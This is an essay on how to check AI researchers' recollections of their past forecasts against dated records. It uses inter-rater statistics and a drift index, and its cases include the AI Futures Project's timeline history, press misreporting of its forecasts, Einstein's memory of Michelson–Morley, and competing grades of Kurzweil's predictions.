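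Next, the checker makes sure that the account and the record concern the same thing. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave a median of 2050 for transformative AI, which she defined as software able to raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's post, one participant guessed that her median for an AI that could kill everyone and run the economy by itself would have been about 2056. If that guess is right and Cotra now recalled "2056" for the more demanding milestone, a checker who ignored the definitions would wrongly conclude that she had misremembered her forecast by six years. If the old record gives only a probability, such as 30% by 2040, asking what probability the person remembers is better than converting the record into a median.

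### Rating the match

The checker can give one of four verdicts: match, partial match, mismatch or not checkable. The checker should decide in advance how close a match must be, such as within two years for a date or five percentage points for a probability. A partial match means that some of the account agrees with the record. For example, Cummings's statement partially matched because his 2019 post was about pandemics, but the passage on coronaviruses was added in 2020. "Not checkable" means that no record bears on the claim. The checker should report how many claims get this verdict, because otherwise a researcher with two matches and thirty uncheckable claims would appear to have remembered everything correctly.

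Ideally, at least two people give verdicts independently, without knowing who wrote the texts or how events turned out. A rater who likes a researcher will tend to read "I'm sceptical that this scales" more generously. Names are easy to remove, though people in a small field may recognise each other's arguments. It is harder to hide the outcome, because every rater knows that language models improved. A partial solution is to show raters the two statements in random order, without dates, and ask only whether they express the same belief.

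The raters should also report how often they agreed. The percentage of agreement can mislead, because two people who call almost everything a match will agree most of the time even if they never read the texts. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. If *pₒ* is the proportion of cases on which the raters agreed and *pₑ* is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, then

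κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Suppose two raters judge 50 accounts, using only "match" and "mismatch" to keep the arithmetic short:

| | Rater B: match | Rater B: mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: match | 30 | 5 |
| Rater A: mismatch | 5 | 10 |

The two raters agreed on 40 of the 50 accounts, so the observed agreement, *pₒ*, is 0.80. Each rater said "match" 70% of the time. If they had assigned verdicts at random in those proportions, both would have said "match" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and "mismatch" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so the agreement expected by chance, *pₑ*, is 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means the raters achieved roughly half the agreement possible beyond chance.

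Suppose instead that the two raters had both said "match" 40 times, disagreed 10 times (five each way) and never both said "mismatch". They would still have agreed on 80% of the accounts. But each would have said "match" 90% of the time, so they would be expected to agree 82% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of −0.11. They would have done no better than chance, and any single "mismatch" in their results would be unreliable.

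The same formula works with all four verdicts, but it counts a disagreement between "match" and "partial match" as heavily as one between "match" and "mismatch". Weighted versions of kappa fix this. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, also works with more than two raters and with missing verdicts. With only five or six accounts, any of these numbers would change a lot if one rater changed one verdict, so printing each rater's verdict and reasons is more informative. High agreement also doesn't prove the raters right, since they may share a mistaken idea of what a term meant in 2015.

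### Measuring how far a memory has drifted

Where the belief is a number, the checker can also measure how far the memory has moved towards what the person thinks now:

drift = (recalled − original) / (current − original)

Suppose a researcher's median estimate for AGI was 2050 in 2018 and is 2030 today, but they remember the 2018 estimate as 2040. The drift is (2040 − 2050) / (2030 − 2050) = −10 / −20 = 0.5, so the remembered date is halfway between the old estimate and the current one.

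A drift of 0 means that the person remembered their past view correctly, and a drift of 1 means that they attributed their present view to their past self. Consistency bias would produce values in between. A negative drift means that the person exaggerated how much their view changed. For example, if a researcher's median went from 2050 to 2030 and they remember having said 2060, the drift is −0.5. A drift above 1 means that the remembered view lies beyond the present one, as when the same researcher remembers having said 2025.

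The formula for drift is almost the same as one that Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues (1988) used in *Hindsight bias: An interaction of automatic and motivational factors?* They asked biology students for numerical estimates, told them the correct answers and, a week after the estimates, asked them to recall their original estimates. Their index divides the shift in memory by the distance between the original estimate and the correct answer. For example, a student who guessed that a hundred-mark note was 15 cm long, learned that it was 15.9 cm, and remembered having guessed 15.3 cm would score 0.3 / 0.9, or 33%. Drift uses the person's current belief instead of the correct answer, so it works for forecasts about the 2040s, whose correct answers nobody knows yet.

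Their results also show how noisy this ratio is. Among the answers from 59 students to 88 questions, the ratio was exactly 0 for 35.1%, above 0 but no higher than 1 for 30.9%, negative for 18.4%, and above 1 for 12.4%. (The rest were missing or undefined.) After only a week, nearly a third of the answers were outside the range that the theory predicts. A drift of −0.3 or 1.4 in a single AI researcher is therefore not unusual.

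Hell and colleagues had planned to average the scores but used medians instead, because they found the averages meaningless. If a student wrote 153 instead of 15.3, the score for the banknote would be 15,333%, and a few such answers would outweigh all the others. Kaida and Kaida (2023), in *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias*, used the same index but dropped scores beyond 100% in either direction, which removed about two answers in twenty. That would be a bad rule for AI researchers' accounts, because a score below −100% can come from a dramatic conversion story as well as from a slip of the pen, and such stories are one of the things a checker wants to find.

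Drift is undefined if the person's view hasn't changed, because the formula divides by zero, and it is unreliable if the view has barely changed. Someone who said 2031, now says 2030 and remembers saying 2032 has a drift of −1, the same as someone who went from 2050 to 2030 and remembers saying 2070. The second person's memory is off by twenty years, but the first's is off by only one, which rounding alone could cause. When the AI Futures Project plots an old forecast that gives only a year, it assumes the middle of that year because it has no record of which month the forecaster meant.

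The measured drift also depends on the scale. Suppose someone once gave an event a 1% chance, now gives it 50%, and remembers having said 10%. Measured in percentage points, the drift is 9/49, or 0.18. Measured in log-odds, which give more weight to the step from 1% to 10%, it is 0.52. Either scale is valid, but the checker has to choose one before seeing the results.

For these reasons, the checker should always report the plain error as well. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* uses such a measure. It subtracts the original expectation from the remembered one and counts the difference as positive if it points towards the outcome. Participants' memories moved towards the outcome by 7.2 points on average, yet the same participants rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable afterwards than before. A researcher who says "nobody could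 have seen this coming" may therefore remember their forecast as more accurate than it was.

Drift is also a poor basis for ranking researchers by how well they remember, because most have left only a few numbers to check. Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in their overview of hindsight research, warn that such measures are sometimes unreliable, so a person who scores high on one set of questions may score low on the next.

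An archive also lacks the control questions that psychologists use. In the usual experiment, as Pohl and colleagues (2018) describe it, participants learn the correct answers to some questions but not to others. Their memories normally shift in a consistent direction only for the questions they have learned the answers to, which shows that learning the answer caused the shift. Nobody can find out what a researcher would remember if language models had stopped improving in 2019. The closest substitute is to ask the same person about old beliefs they have had little reason to revise. If they misremember those by just as much, ordinary forgetting may explain the whole error.

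### Kokotajlo's preferred title for AI 2027

In a late 2025 discussion, Kokotajlo recalled something, looked it up and published what he found. Below the post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky complained that calling a scenario "AI 2027" would damage its creators' credibility once 2027 came. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have picked another title if Yudkowsky had objected in time. He said that "AI 2027" hadn't been his top choice and that he remembered arguing for a while for his preferred title, "What Superintelligence Looks Like".

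Somebody asked Kokotajlo which name had been his top choice. The team had run a survey to choose the name, so he checked his answers. He had put "What 2027 Looks Like" first, "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third.

The survey supports one claim in his comment, may contradict another, and can't settle a third. He was right that "AI 2027" hadn't been his top choice. He was wrong about his "preferred title" if that means the one he liked best when he filled in the survey. But he also said that he argued for the title "for a while", and a survey from one occasion can't show what he argued for in the weeks before or after it, though emails or meeting notes might.

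Kokotajlo then added that the team had discussed titles at length before the survey, and that he had been persuaded the title should be short and include "27". As far as he could recall, his favourite had originally been "What 2027 Looks Like", with "What Superintelligence Looks Like" second. The preference for a short title with "27" would explain why "What Superintelligence Looks Like" fell behind "Crunchtime 2027", but even by this account it was not his first choice. Perhaps he argued for it after his favourite was ruled out, though nothing he posted establishes that.

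Other records help a little. Kokotajlo used "What Superintelligence Looks Like" as an unofficial subtitle when he posted the scenario on LessWrong in April 2025, so he evidently liked the phrase then. He introduced the scenario there as the continuation of *What 2026 Looks Like* that he had once meant to write, which fits his having ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first. Another participant pointed out that the survey had paired "What Superintelligence Looks Like" with the web address superintelligence2027.com. That option would have removed the year from the title but not from the address, so it would have met only part of Yudkowsky's objection.

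The fairest overall verdict is that the account partly matches the archive. Any error was in the direction that consistency bias predicts, because by the time of the discussion Kokotajlo thought that "What Superintelligence Looks Like" was the only one of his three choices that would have been better than "AI 2027". Treating ranks as numbers, the original rank was 3 and both the current and recalled ranks were 1, which gives a drift of 1. That figure suggests a complete rewriting of the past, but only if "preferred" means "ranked first in the survey", so the verdict should come before the arithmetic.

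### Other explanations of a mismatch

A poor memory is only one possible reason for a mismatch, and the checker should rule out the others before settling on it.

The person's view may have changed between the date they describe and the date of the record. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median was around 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by that November. If he said "in 2020 I thought 2050" and a critic produced his November comment, the two statements would appear to differ by twenty years, though both could be accurate. Knowing only the year is not enough when someone's view is changing quickly.

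Publication can also lag behind belief. When Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028, the team left the scenario set in 2027. Astral Codex Ten explained at the time that 2027 was still his single most likely year and that changing the story would have been annoying. The gap can be longer for a research report. Open Philanthropy's Tom Davidson published a report on takeoff speeds about two months after ChatGPT came out, but someone who had worked on the engineering replied in the discussion below Yudkowsky's post that the basic model had existed in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021. If that is right, the work began before ChatGPT came out, though the publication date might suggest that ChatGPT prompted it. The reply is also a retrospective account, so the spreadsheet's version history would be stronger evidence.

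Some remarks aren't meant literally. In December 2022, while arguing that AGI would take surprisingly long to arrive, Yudkowsky tweeted that parents conceiving then might have a fair chance of seeing their child reach kindergarten. One reader worked out when such a child would start kindergarten and, by what he called a generous interpretation, inferred a median of late 2028 for AI killing everyone. The tweet is some evidence of Yudkowsky's mood and expectations, but much weaker evidence than a number he gave in answer to a question. A clearer case is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote on Reddit in September 2023 that AGI had been achieved internally. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*, he then edited the comment to say he was joking. A checker who had saved only the first version would have a real, correctly dated statement that badly misrepresents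 what Altman believed.

A person may have been speaking for an organisation, or a reader may have only assumed so. Yudkowsky took Cotra's report as representative of Open Philanthropy's view in 2020, but others objected that the organisation had no official view and that many of its staff expected AI sooner. If an employee remembers having a median forecast of 2035, a colleague's report that gives 2050 doesn't contradict them, even if their employer published it.

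The record may also be incomplete, sometimes because people deliberately kept their views out of it. One participant in the same discussion recalled a private event in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. They feared that speaking openly would draw others into the field without convincing them of the danger. If this is accurate, a search of public posts from 2018 would make those people look less worried about short timelines than they were.

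Another participant wished that people would publish *hashes* of beliefs they can't disclose. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. Anyone with the text can recalculate the hash, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to a long, unpredictable text. A researcher could write down a forecast in 2026, post its hash and reveal the forecast in 2031, and readers could confirm that the text hadn't changed. The text has to include some random characters, because otherwise a reader could try "my median is 2030", "my median is 2031" and so on until a hash matched. Someone could also post hashes of ten different forecasts and later reveal only the best one, unless readers insist on seeing all ten.

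To show that someone deliberately misdescribed their past views, a checker would need evidence of what they knew when they gave the account, such as proof that they had reread their old post the day before.

### How historians check scientists' memories

Historians of science have long compared recollections with archives, and they rely heavily on notebooks, drafts and private letters. These documents were often written closer to the event than a published paper, usually with less thought for how the writer would look to posterity. The historian Frederic Holmes reconstructed the biochemist Hans Krebs's discoveries from his laboratory notebooks and discussed them at length with Krebs. Showing someone their notebook is a good way to find out what happened, but it spoils any test of how well they remember it, so a checker has to decide which they want to find out.

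One well-documented case is Albert Einstein's recollection of how he learned of the Michelson–Morley experiment. The experiment, done in 1887, failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. Textbooks often present special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, as a response to this result. In February 1950 the physicist Robert Shankland asked him how he had learned of the experiment. By Shankland's account, Einstein said he had come across it in the physicist Hendrik Lorentz's writings, but only after 1905. When Shankland asked again in October 1952, Einstein said he wasn't sure when he had first heard of it.

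Einstein's letters to Mileva Marić, a fellow student whom he later married, became widely available in 1987. In one from September 1899, he told her he had read an interesting paper by the physicist Wilhelm Wien about motion through the ether. Wien's paper discusses the Michelson–Morley experiment, as does a book by Lorentz that Einstein read before 1905.

Einstein's first answer to Shankland is therefore a mismatch, unless he missed the passage in both works. His second answer, in 1952, was that he hadn't been conscious of the experiment influencing him directly. The letter to Marić doesn't show whether that was true. It shows what he had read at the age of twenty, but a student can read about an experiment among several others without giving it much thought.

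## Forecast histories that researchers compiled themselves

A few AI researchers have searched their own archives and published what they found. The most detailed example is a January 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, in which Lifland lists, in 26 dated entries, when he and Kokotajlo expected AGI. He was responding to newspapers that, in the project's view, had misreported how far his and Kokotajlo's forecasts had moved.

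### How the press turned a short delay into a long one

On 6 January 2026 the Guardian ran a story, which also appeared as the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, about how Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Inc, a business magazine, went further. According to its article *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo had predicted that the world would end in April 2027, and he now expected superintelligence in 2034. (*Superintelligence* is AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.)

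The April 2027 claim is easy to check against the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and his interviewer recount on AXRP that superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and that AI kills almost everyone in 2030 in only one of the two endings.

The 2034 figure has a more complicated origin. In December 2025 the project had released a new forecasting model, and the model's website opened with a prediction based on Lifland's settings. The AI Futures Project says that several newspapers took this for Kokotajlo's view and compared it with 2027, which had been the scenario's modal year. The reported delay therefore mixed two people and two kinds of statistic. Comparing like with like gives much smaller changes:

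| Comparison | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1–2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | end of 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| The press comparison | 2027, a mode for AGI | 2034, for superintelligence and apparently from Lifland's settings | 7 years |

The early 2026 modes come from Lifland's description in the interview, so they are less certain than the medians.

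The project also complained that some articles implied it had been confident about 2027. Its members say they never were, and their records support them. If Kokotajlo's median was in 2028 when the scenario came out, he thought AGI had less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Even in February 2024, when his median was 2027, he wrote only that the chance would reach 50% around then.

The journalists had some excuse. The project concedes that it hadn't reported its old medians or new mode very prominently. The scenario had a year in its title, and its introduction called it the authors' "best guess". But a careful reader could have found the right figures. In April 2025 Astral Codex Ten had suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", since other members of the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

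Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) also added a note to the introduction of *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later. They dated the note 22 November 2025, more than six weeks before the Guardian's story. But it now links to forecasts from 26 January 2026, so somebody has edited it since, though probably only to update the link.

The project's correction didn't stop the error from spreading. In *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, published on a small AI news site in October 2026, Voss (2026) wrote that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. Both dates are wrong. Voss reported a mode as a median and a date for superintelligence as a date for AGI.

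### What supports each date

Lifland's list gives a median for Kokotajlo at fifteen points, but the evidence for them varies a lot:

| Date | Median in the list | Evidence in the list |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | inference from a forecast of 30% by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | inference from a forecast of 40% by 2040 |
| November 2020 | 2030 | quotation about a "point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | later recollection |
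| Early 2022 | 2029 | later recollection |
| December 2022 | 2027 | quotation about shorter timelines, without the new date |
| November 2023 | 2027 | estimate for automating 99% of fully remote jobs |
| January 2024 | 2027 | no quotation |
| February 2024 | 2027 | quotation: 50% chance in about three years |
| January 2025 | 2027 | quotation |
| February 2025 | 2028 | quotation |
| April 2025 | 2028 | Astral Codex Ten's report, about the intelligence explosion |
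| August 2025 | end of 2029 | quotation |
| November 2025 | 2030 | quotation |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | published forecast |

None of the six medians from before 2023 comes from a statement Kokotajlo made at the time about his median for AGI. The November 2020 quotation is from the right date, but it is about the point after which people can no longer prevent an AI takeover, which could come before or after AGI. The project's graph therefore has the weakest evidence for its steepest part, the fall from 2070 to 2027.

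Kokotajlo's timelines did shorten a lot, as his stated probabilities show without being converted into medians. He gave 30% by 2040 in 2018 and 40% by 2040 in early 2020. By November 2020 he gave 50% by 2030 to a related event.

The February 2024 quotation is good evidence for a different reason. Kokotajlo mentioned his AGI forecast in passing while explaining when he expected to need some money, so he had little reason to word it to make himself look prescient later.

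The list also gives conflicting dates for when Kokotajlo joined OpenAI. In one entry he recalls joining "in early 2022", when his median was 2029. In another, Lifland writes that Kokotajlo joined in late 2022 and that his median dropped to 2027. An employment contract or an announcement from that year would settle the question, but the list cites neither. The date affects how a reader explains the change in his forecast. If Kokotajlo joined late in the year, his forecast moved at about the time he started, and something he saw inside the company may have caused it. If he joined early, he could have worked there for months before changing his mind.

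### Turning "30% by 2040" into a median

The entry for 2018 shows how much an inferred median depends on assumptions. Suppose machines have the same chance, *h*, of matching human intelligence in every year in which they haven't yet done so. The chance that they still haven't after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. There are 22 years from 2018 to 2040, so a 30% chance of arrival by then means that

(1 − *h*)^22 = 0.70

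which makes *h* about 1.6% a year. The median is the point at which the chance of no arrival falls to 50%:

*t* = 22 × ln 0.50 / ln 0.70 ≈ 42.8 years

That gives a date of about 2061, nine years earlier than the 2070 in the list. The same method turns the early 2020 forecast of 40% by 2040 into a median of about 2047, close to the 2050 in the list.

Other assumptions fit the 30% equally well but give very different medians:

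| Yearly chance, if machines haven't arrived yet | Median |
|---|---|
| Rises steadily from zero in 2018 | 2049 |
| Rises slightly, so that each calendar year gets an equal share of the probability | 2055 |
| Stays constant | 2061 |
| Falls by a third after 2040 | 2071 |
| Falls by half after 2040 | 2082 |

To get 2070, Kokotajlo would have had to think that success would become noticeably less likely each year after 2040. He may have thought so, but the project doesn't explain how it chose the figure.

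Lifland's entries allow a rough test of the constant-chance method, because in July 2022 he gave both a probability (about 20% by 2036) and a median (about 2050). From the 20% figure, the method gives a median in the mid-2060s, about fifteen years too late. His earlier views were roughly like Karnofsky's, which were more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. From the 10% figure, the method gives a median as late as 2120.

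In both cases the forecaster expected the yearly chance to rise for a while. If Kokotajlo thought similarly in 2018, his median was earlier than 2061, and the list's 2070 is even further from it. But he may not have, and he may never have worked out a median.

Adding medians can also mislead. For April 2025, Lifland got 2031 for AGI by adding a year to 2030, his median for a superhuman coder. On AXRP he warned about this kind of arithmetic. His medians for automated coding and AGI were then three years apart, yet his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. This is because the time until automated coding and the time from then to AGI could both turn out to be very long. For example, suppose a project has two independent stages, each with a median of one year and a constant chance of finishing at any moment. The median for the whole project is about 2.4 years. Adding a year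 to 2030 may therefore have put AGI slightly too early.

### Later statements compared with the list

In February 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that his median was now in 2028, up from "the 2027 it's been at since 2022". The list also gives 2027 in every entry from December 2022 to January 2025, but the quotation under December 2022 says only that his timelines had shortened somewhat, and the earliest dated figure of 2027 is from November 2023. Lifland may have taken the December 2022 figure from the February 2025 remark, in which case both rest on the same recollection. The remark matches the record from November 2023 onwards, but the list provides no independent check for the year before.

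Lifland remembered his past forecasts well in his AXRP interview. He said his median for AGI had been around 2031 when *AI 2027* came out, and more like the mid-2030s a year before. The list has 2031 for April 2025, 2035 for mid-2024 and 2038 for January 2024. He also remembered that work on the group's first timelines model had shortened his forecast, which is the reason listed for his December 2024 forecast.

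He slightly understated how much his forecasts had changed since, saying that he had moved them back by "one to three years or something like that". In the list, his AGI forecast moved from 2031 to the start of 2035, or about three and a half years if 2031 means the middle of that year. For coding, he compared a 2030 forecast for the superhuman coder with a 2032 forecast for the Automated Coder, which is easier to reach. The delay for a single milestone would have been more than two years. These errors make his views look a little steadier than they were, as consistency bias would, though he was obviously speaking loosely.

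AXRP released the episode on 3 August 2026 but evidently recorded it between February and early April, since Lifland treats the January forecasts as the group's latest and mentions an AI model released in February. He had therefore compiled the list at most a couple of months before the conversation, not the six or so that the release date suggests. Anyone who assumed the conversation took place in August would also have thought he was wrong about his current views, because he gave his median for the Automated Coder as 2032, and by August it was January 2030.

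### Forgotten reasons

Lifland's list shows that a researcher can have a record of a forecast but no longer know the reason for it. His median for AGI moved from 2050 to 2038 between July 2022 and January 2024, and then to 2035 by mid-2024. He can only guess at the reasons, though for the first change he mentions GPT-4 and an update to Cotra's forecast. The two changes account for 15 of the 29 years by which his median fell between 2021 and April 2025, so he can't confidently explain about half of the biggest shift in his views.

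His reasons for older forecasts are sometimes better documented than his reasons for newer ones. In July 2022 he wrote that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, two tests of AI models' mathematics and general knowledge. That reason is still on record because he published it alongside his new number. The later 2038 figure comes from a workshop survey, and he seems to have no note of why he chose it.

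His reasons become detailed again from December 2024. By then the group was building a model, and he could attribute changes in his forecast to its results or to corrections of its mistakes. For April 2025, he explains that two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. He chose 2030 because he put some weight on the model being wrong and on other methods that gave later dates. None of the changes he can explain this fully was larger than three years, and he has forgotten what caused the twelve-year move from 2050 to 2038.

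People also quickly forget exactly what their reasons were when they have no list to consult. Asked on AXRP why *AI 2027* had two endings, Lifland said he was trying to remember the biggest reasons. He then gave several, including that the team wanted to show what success might look like and worried that a single ending would make it seem overconfident. The scenario's introduction gives only one reason, the wish to depict a more hopeful ending, which fits the first of these. The worry about overconfidence may have been just as real, but it would also come to mind easily after a year of complaints that the scenario was overconfident.

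### The forecasts since January 2026

The newspapers had reported that Kokotajlo was moving his forecasts later. He soon moved them earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, give these medians for the Automated Coder:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
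| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April the group gave its reasons in some detail. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had measured faster growth in the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo had been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. He had also thought that an Automated Coder would need to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person three years, and he lowered this to one year. Because the group recorded these reasons at the time, anyone who later asks why his forecast moved that spring can consult them instead of relying on his memory.

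The biggest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. This is roughly AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. The group also gave a 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028, defining AGI as AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually all tasks.

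They attributed the change mainly to a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that people were updating too quickly. He argues that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, while people who expect AGI late mostly doubt the next step, from automated AI research to AI that surpasses experts in every field. That step may need data from outside AI research, which is slow to collect. He links to an earlier article in which he largely endorsed METR's findings, so readers can see what he thought before he changed his mind.

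He also summarises the group's forecast as "they predict superintelligence in 2027", just after giving the 35–65% range correctly. The confusion in January began the same way. The group's title for the update ends with "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". If that is right, people may remember the AI Futures Project as having said 2027 all along. The list will show that in January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was the end of 2030 and Lifland's was 2035.

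Comparisons across these updates still need care. In August the group clarified that it assumes in its forecasts that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Someone with the same view of the technology who allowed for governments slowing AI down would forecast later dates.

### The limits of a self-compiled history

Lifland and Kokotajlo had an interest in how their history looked, since they were defending themselves against critics. They included some unflattering details, such as the 2070 estimate and the forgotten reasons. They also linked to sources for many of the entries, so a sceptic can check those.

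But nobody can tell from the list what its compilers missed or left out. An independent checker could search all of Kokotajlo's public comments from 2022 and 2023 for stated medians, which might also fill the gap between December 2022 and November 2023. If the search found a median of 2032 from the spring of 2023, the list would seem much less reliable. If every median it found was 2027, there would be evidence besides his memory for the claim that his median had been 2027 "since 2022".

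The list also covers only views that were recorded as numbers. Lifland chose the median date for AGI because the group had the most past data on it. He says that takeoff is at least as important to forecast, but he compiled no similar history of the group's views about it. A reader could easily conclude that the two forecasters thought mostly about dates.

Even an accurate record can make a belief look firmer than it was. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. After looking at his numbers more closely, he decided that he was close to Lifland on both milestones and added that his views weren't very stable on reflection. If he had stopped after the first comment, the record would contain a sincere, dated statement of a view that he changed once he checked it.

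Other writers have reviewed their own records on a smaller scale. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed his March 2025 article about whether AGI would arrive by 2030 and concluded that he had underestimated the pace of progress. He links to an archived copy of the article, which is good practice. But the Wayback Machine saved that copy in February 2026, so it excludes any later edits but could include edits made in the eleven months after publication.

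### Habits that made the history possible

Much of the list comes from comments and posts on social media in which Kokotajlo mentioned his median in passing. He often gave a year and sometimes a reason, and the sites dated the text automatically. Metaculus preserved his early probabilities, and the workshop survey preserved one of Lifland's medians. The survey about the title of *AI 2027* later became a useful record too. None of these records took much effort to make at the time.

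The group now keeps better records. It saves each forecast on a page with the date in its address, states which milestone it means, and reports each author's forecast separately. It also publishes the range around the median. In August, Lifland's 10th percentile for the Automated Coder was June 2027, his median was January 2030 and his 90th percentile was October 2070. From these, a journalist can see that he thought 2027 was possible but didn't expect it, and that he thought the wait could be very long. Publishing the modal year as well would help prevent a repeat of the January confusion.

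Researchers' reasons should also be recorded at the time. The workshop survey in January 2024 recorded Lifland's median as 2038. If it had included a question about what had changed his mind, he probably wouldn't have had to guess two years later.

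## Self-assessments compared with outside graders and language models

Lifland and Kokotajlo published a list of their old forecasts. Other forecasters have instead published a score for how often they think they were right. The inventor Ray Kurzweil published a score for the predictions about 2009 that he made in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and outside graders have since assessed the same predictions.

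### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

In January 2010 a blogger listed seven of the predictions that seemed to have failed. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 predictions for 2009 and that 102 were right: 89 were "entirely correct" and 13 were "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, reported the count in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). Later that year, in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book and scored 127 as correct or essentially correct.

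Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he reported that 42% of their ratings were "true" or "weakly true", 46% were "false" or "weakly false", and 12% were undecided.

He describes the method in a companion post, *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*. He split the predictions into 172 statements and recruited volunteers on LessWrong and a Reddit forum about the future. Eighteen people signed up and nine graded statements. Each received the statements in a different random order, so anyone who stopped early would still have graded a random sample. They produced 531 ratings, about three per statement. One volunteer graded all 172 statements, supplying nearly a third of the ratings, but giving each volunteer equal weight hardly changed the result.

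Armstrong allowed Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011. He told the volunteers to read each statement as someone in 1999 would have, and not to give ambiguous ones the benefit of the doubt. As a warning, he made up the prediction "Two mighty towers will fall". It seems to have an obvious meaning after September 2001, but a reader in 1999 could have taken it in many ways.

A second group, from a volunteering site called Youtopia, chose which statements to grade and covered all but one. They were harsher, rating 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. Their instructions were slightly shorter and left out the rule about judging each statement separately from its neighbours, which may explain part of the difference.

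Dan Luu, a programmer who has reviewed the records of several futurists, gives a much lower figure in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. He puts Kurzweil's accuracy at 7% on the same predictions for which Kurzweil claimed 86%. The estimates therefore cover almost the whole scale:

| Grader | Number of predictions | Rated right or nearly right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 | 94% |
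| Kurzweil, later in 2010 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 42% of ratings |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% of ratings |
| Luu | 147 | 7% |

Kurzweil's own accuracy figure is the one that spread. In his earlier review of futurists, Luu quotes Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who had founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, calling it "a stunning 86% accuracy rate".

### Splitting predictions and reading vague words

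Some of the gap comes from how people count predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. This scores 50% if the halves count as two predictions, but it is a failure if they count as one, since expecting ordinary local roads took no foresight.

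Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also lower a forecaster's score. If four statements depend on the same invention, and it never arrives, Kurzweil might count one error where Armstrong's volunteers would count four.

Kurzweil graded his own predictions twice. His score fell from 94% in January to 86% in the later essay because he had found 39 more predictions in the same book. On balance, 25 of the additions were correct or essentially correct and 14 were only partially correct.

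Graders also differ over predictions that are partly right. Armstrong first graded ten predictions himself and found five at least partly true. A reader who counted only predictions that were right in every part put the share at 10–20%.

Vague wording probably matters more. Kurzweil predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, and he defended this by pointing out that people carry computers in shirt pockets and hang them from belt loops. In IEEE Spectrum, Rennie objects to this kind of reading. Kurzweil said in 2005 that computers would "disappear" by 2010, but if a smartphone in a pocket counts as having disappeared, many of his listeners already had one when he said it.

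He also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, and his defence of this prediction changed during the year. In January he wrote that many if not most new semiconductors were 3D chips. In the essay he made this claim only about chips for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices. The essay also cites a forecast that 3D chips using one important technique would make up 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015, which does not support the claim that 3D chips were common in 2009.

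The volunteers may have been wrong too. A commenter on Armstrong's results suggested that the volunteers might not know how far some technologies had spread, and proposed showing them Kurzweil's evidence to see how many ratings changed. This would help separate disagreements about facts from those about wording.

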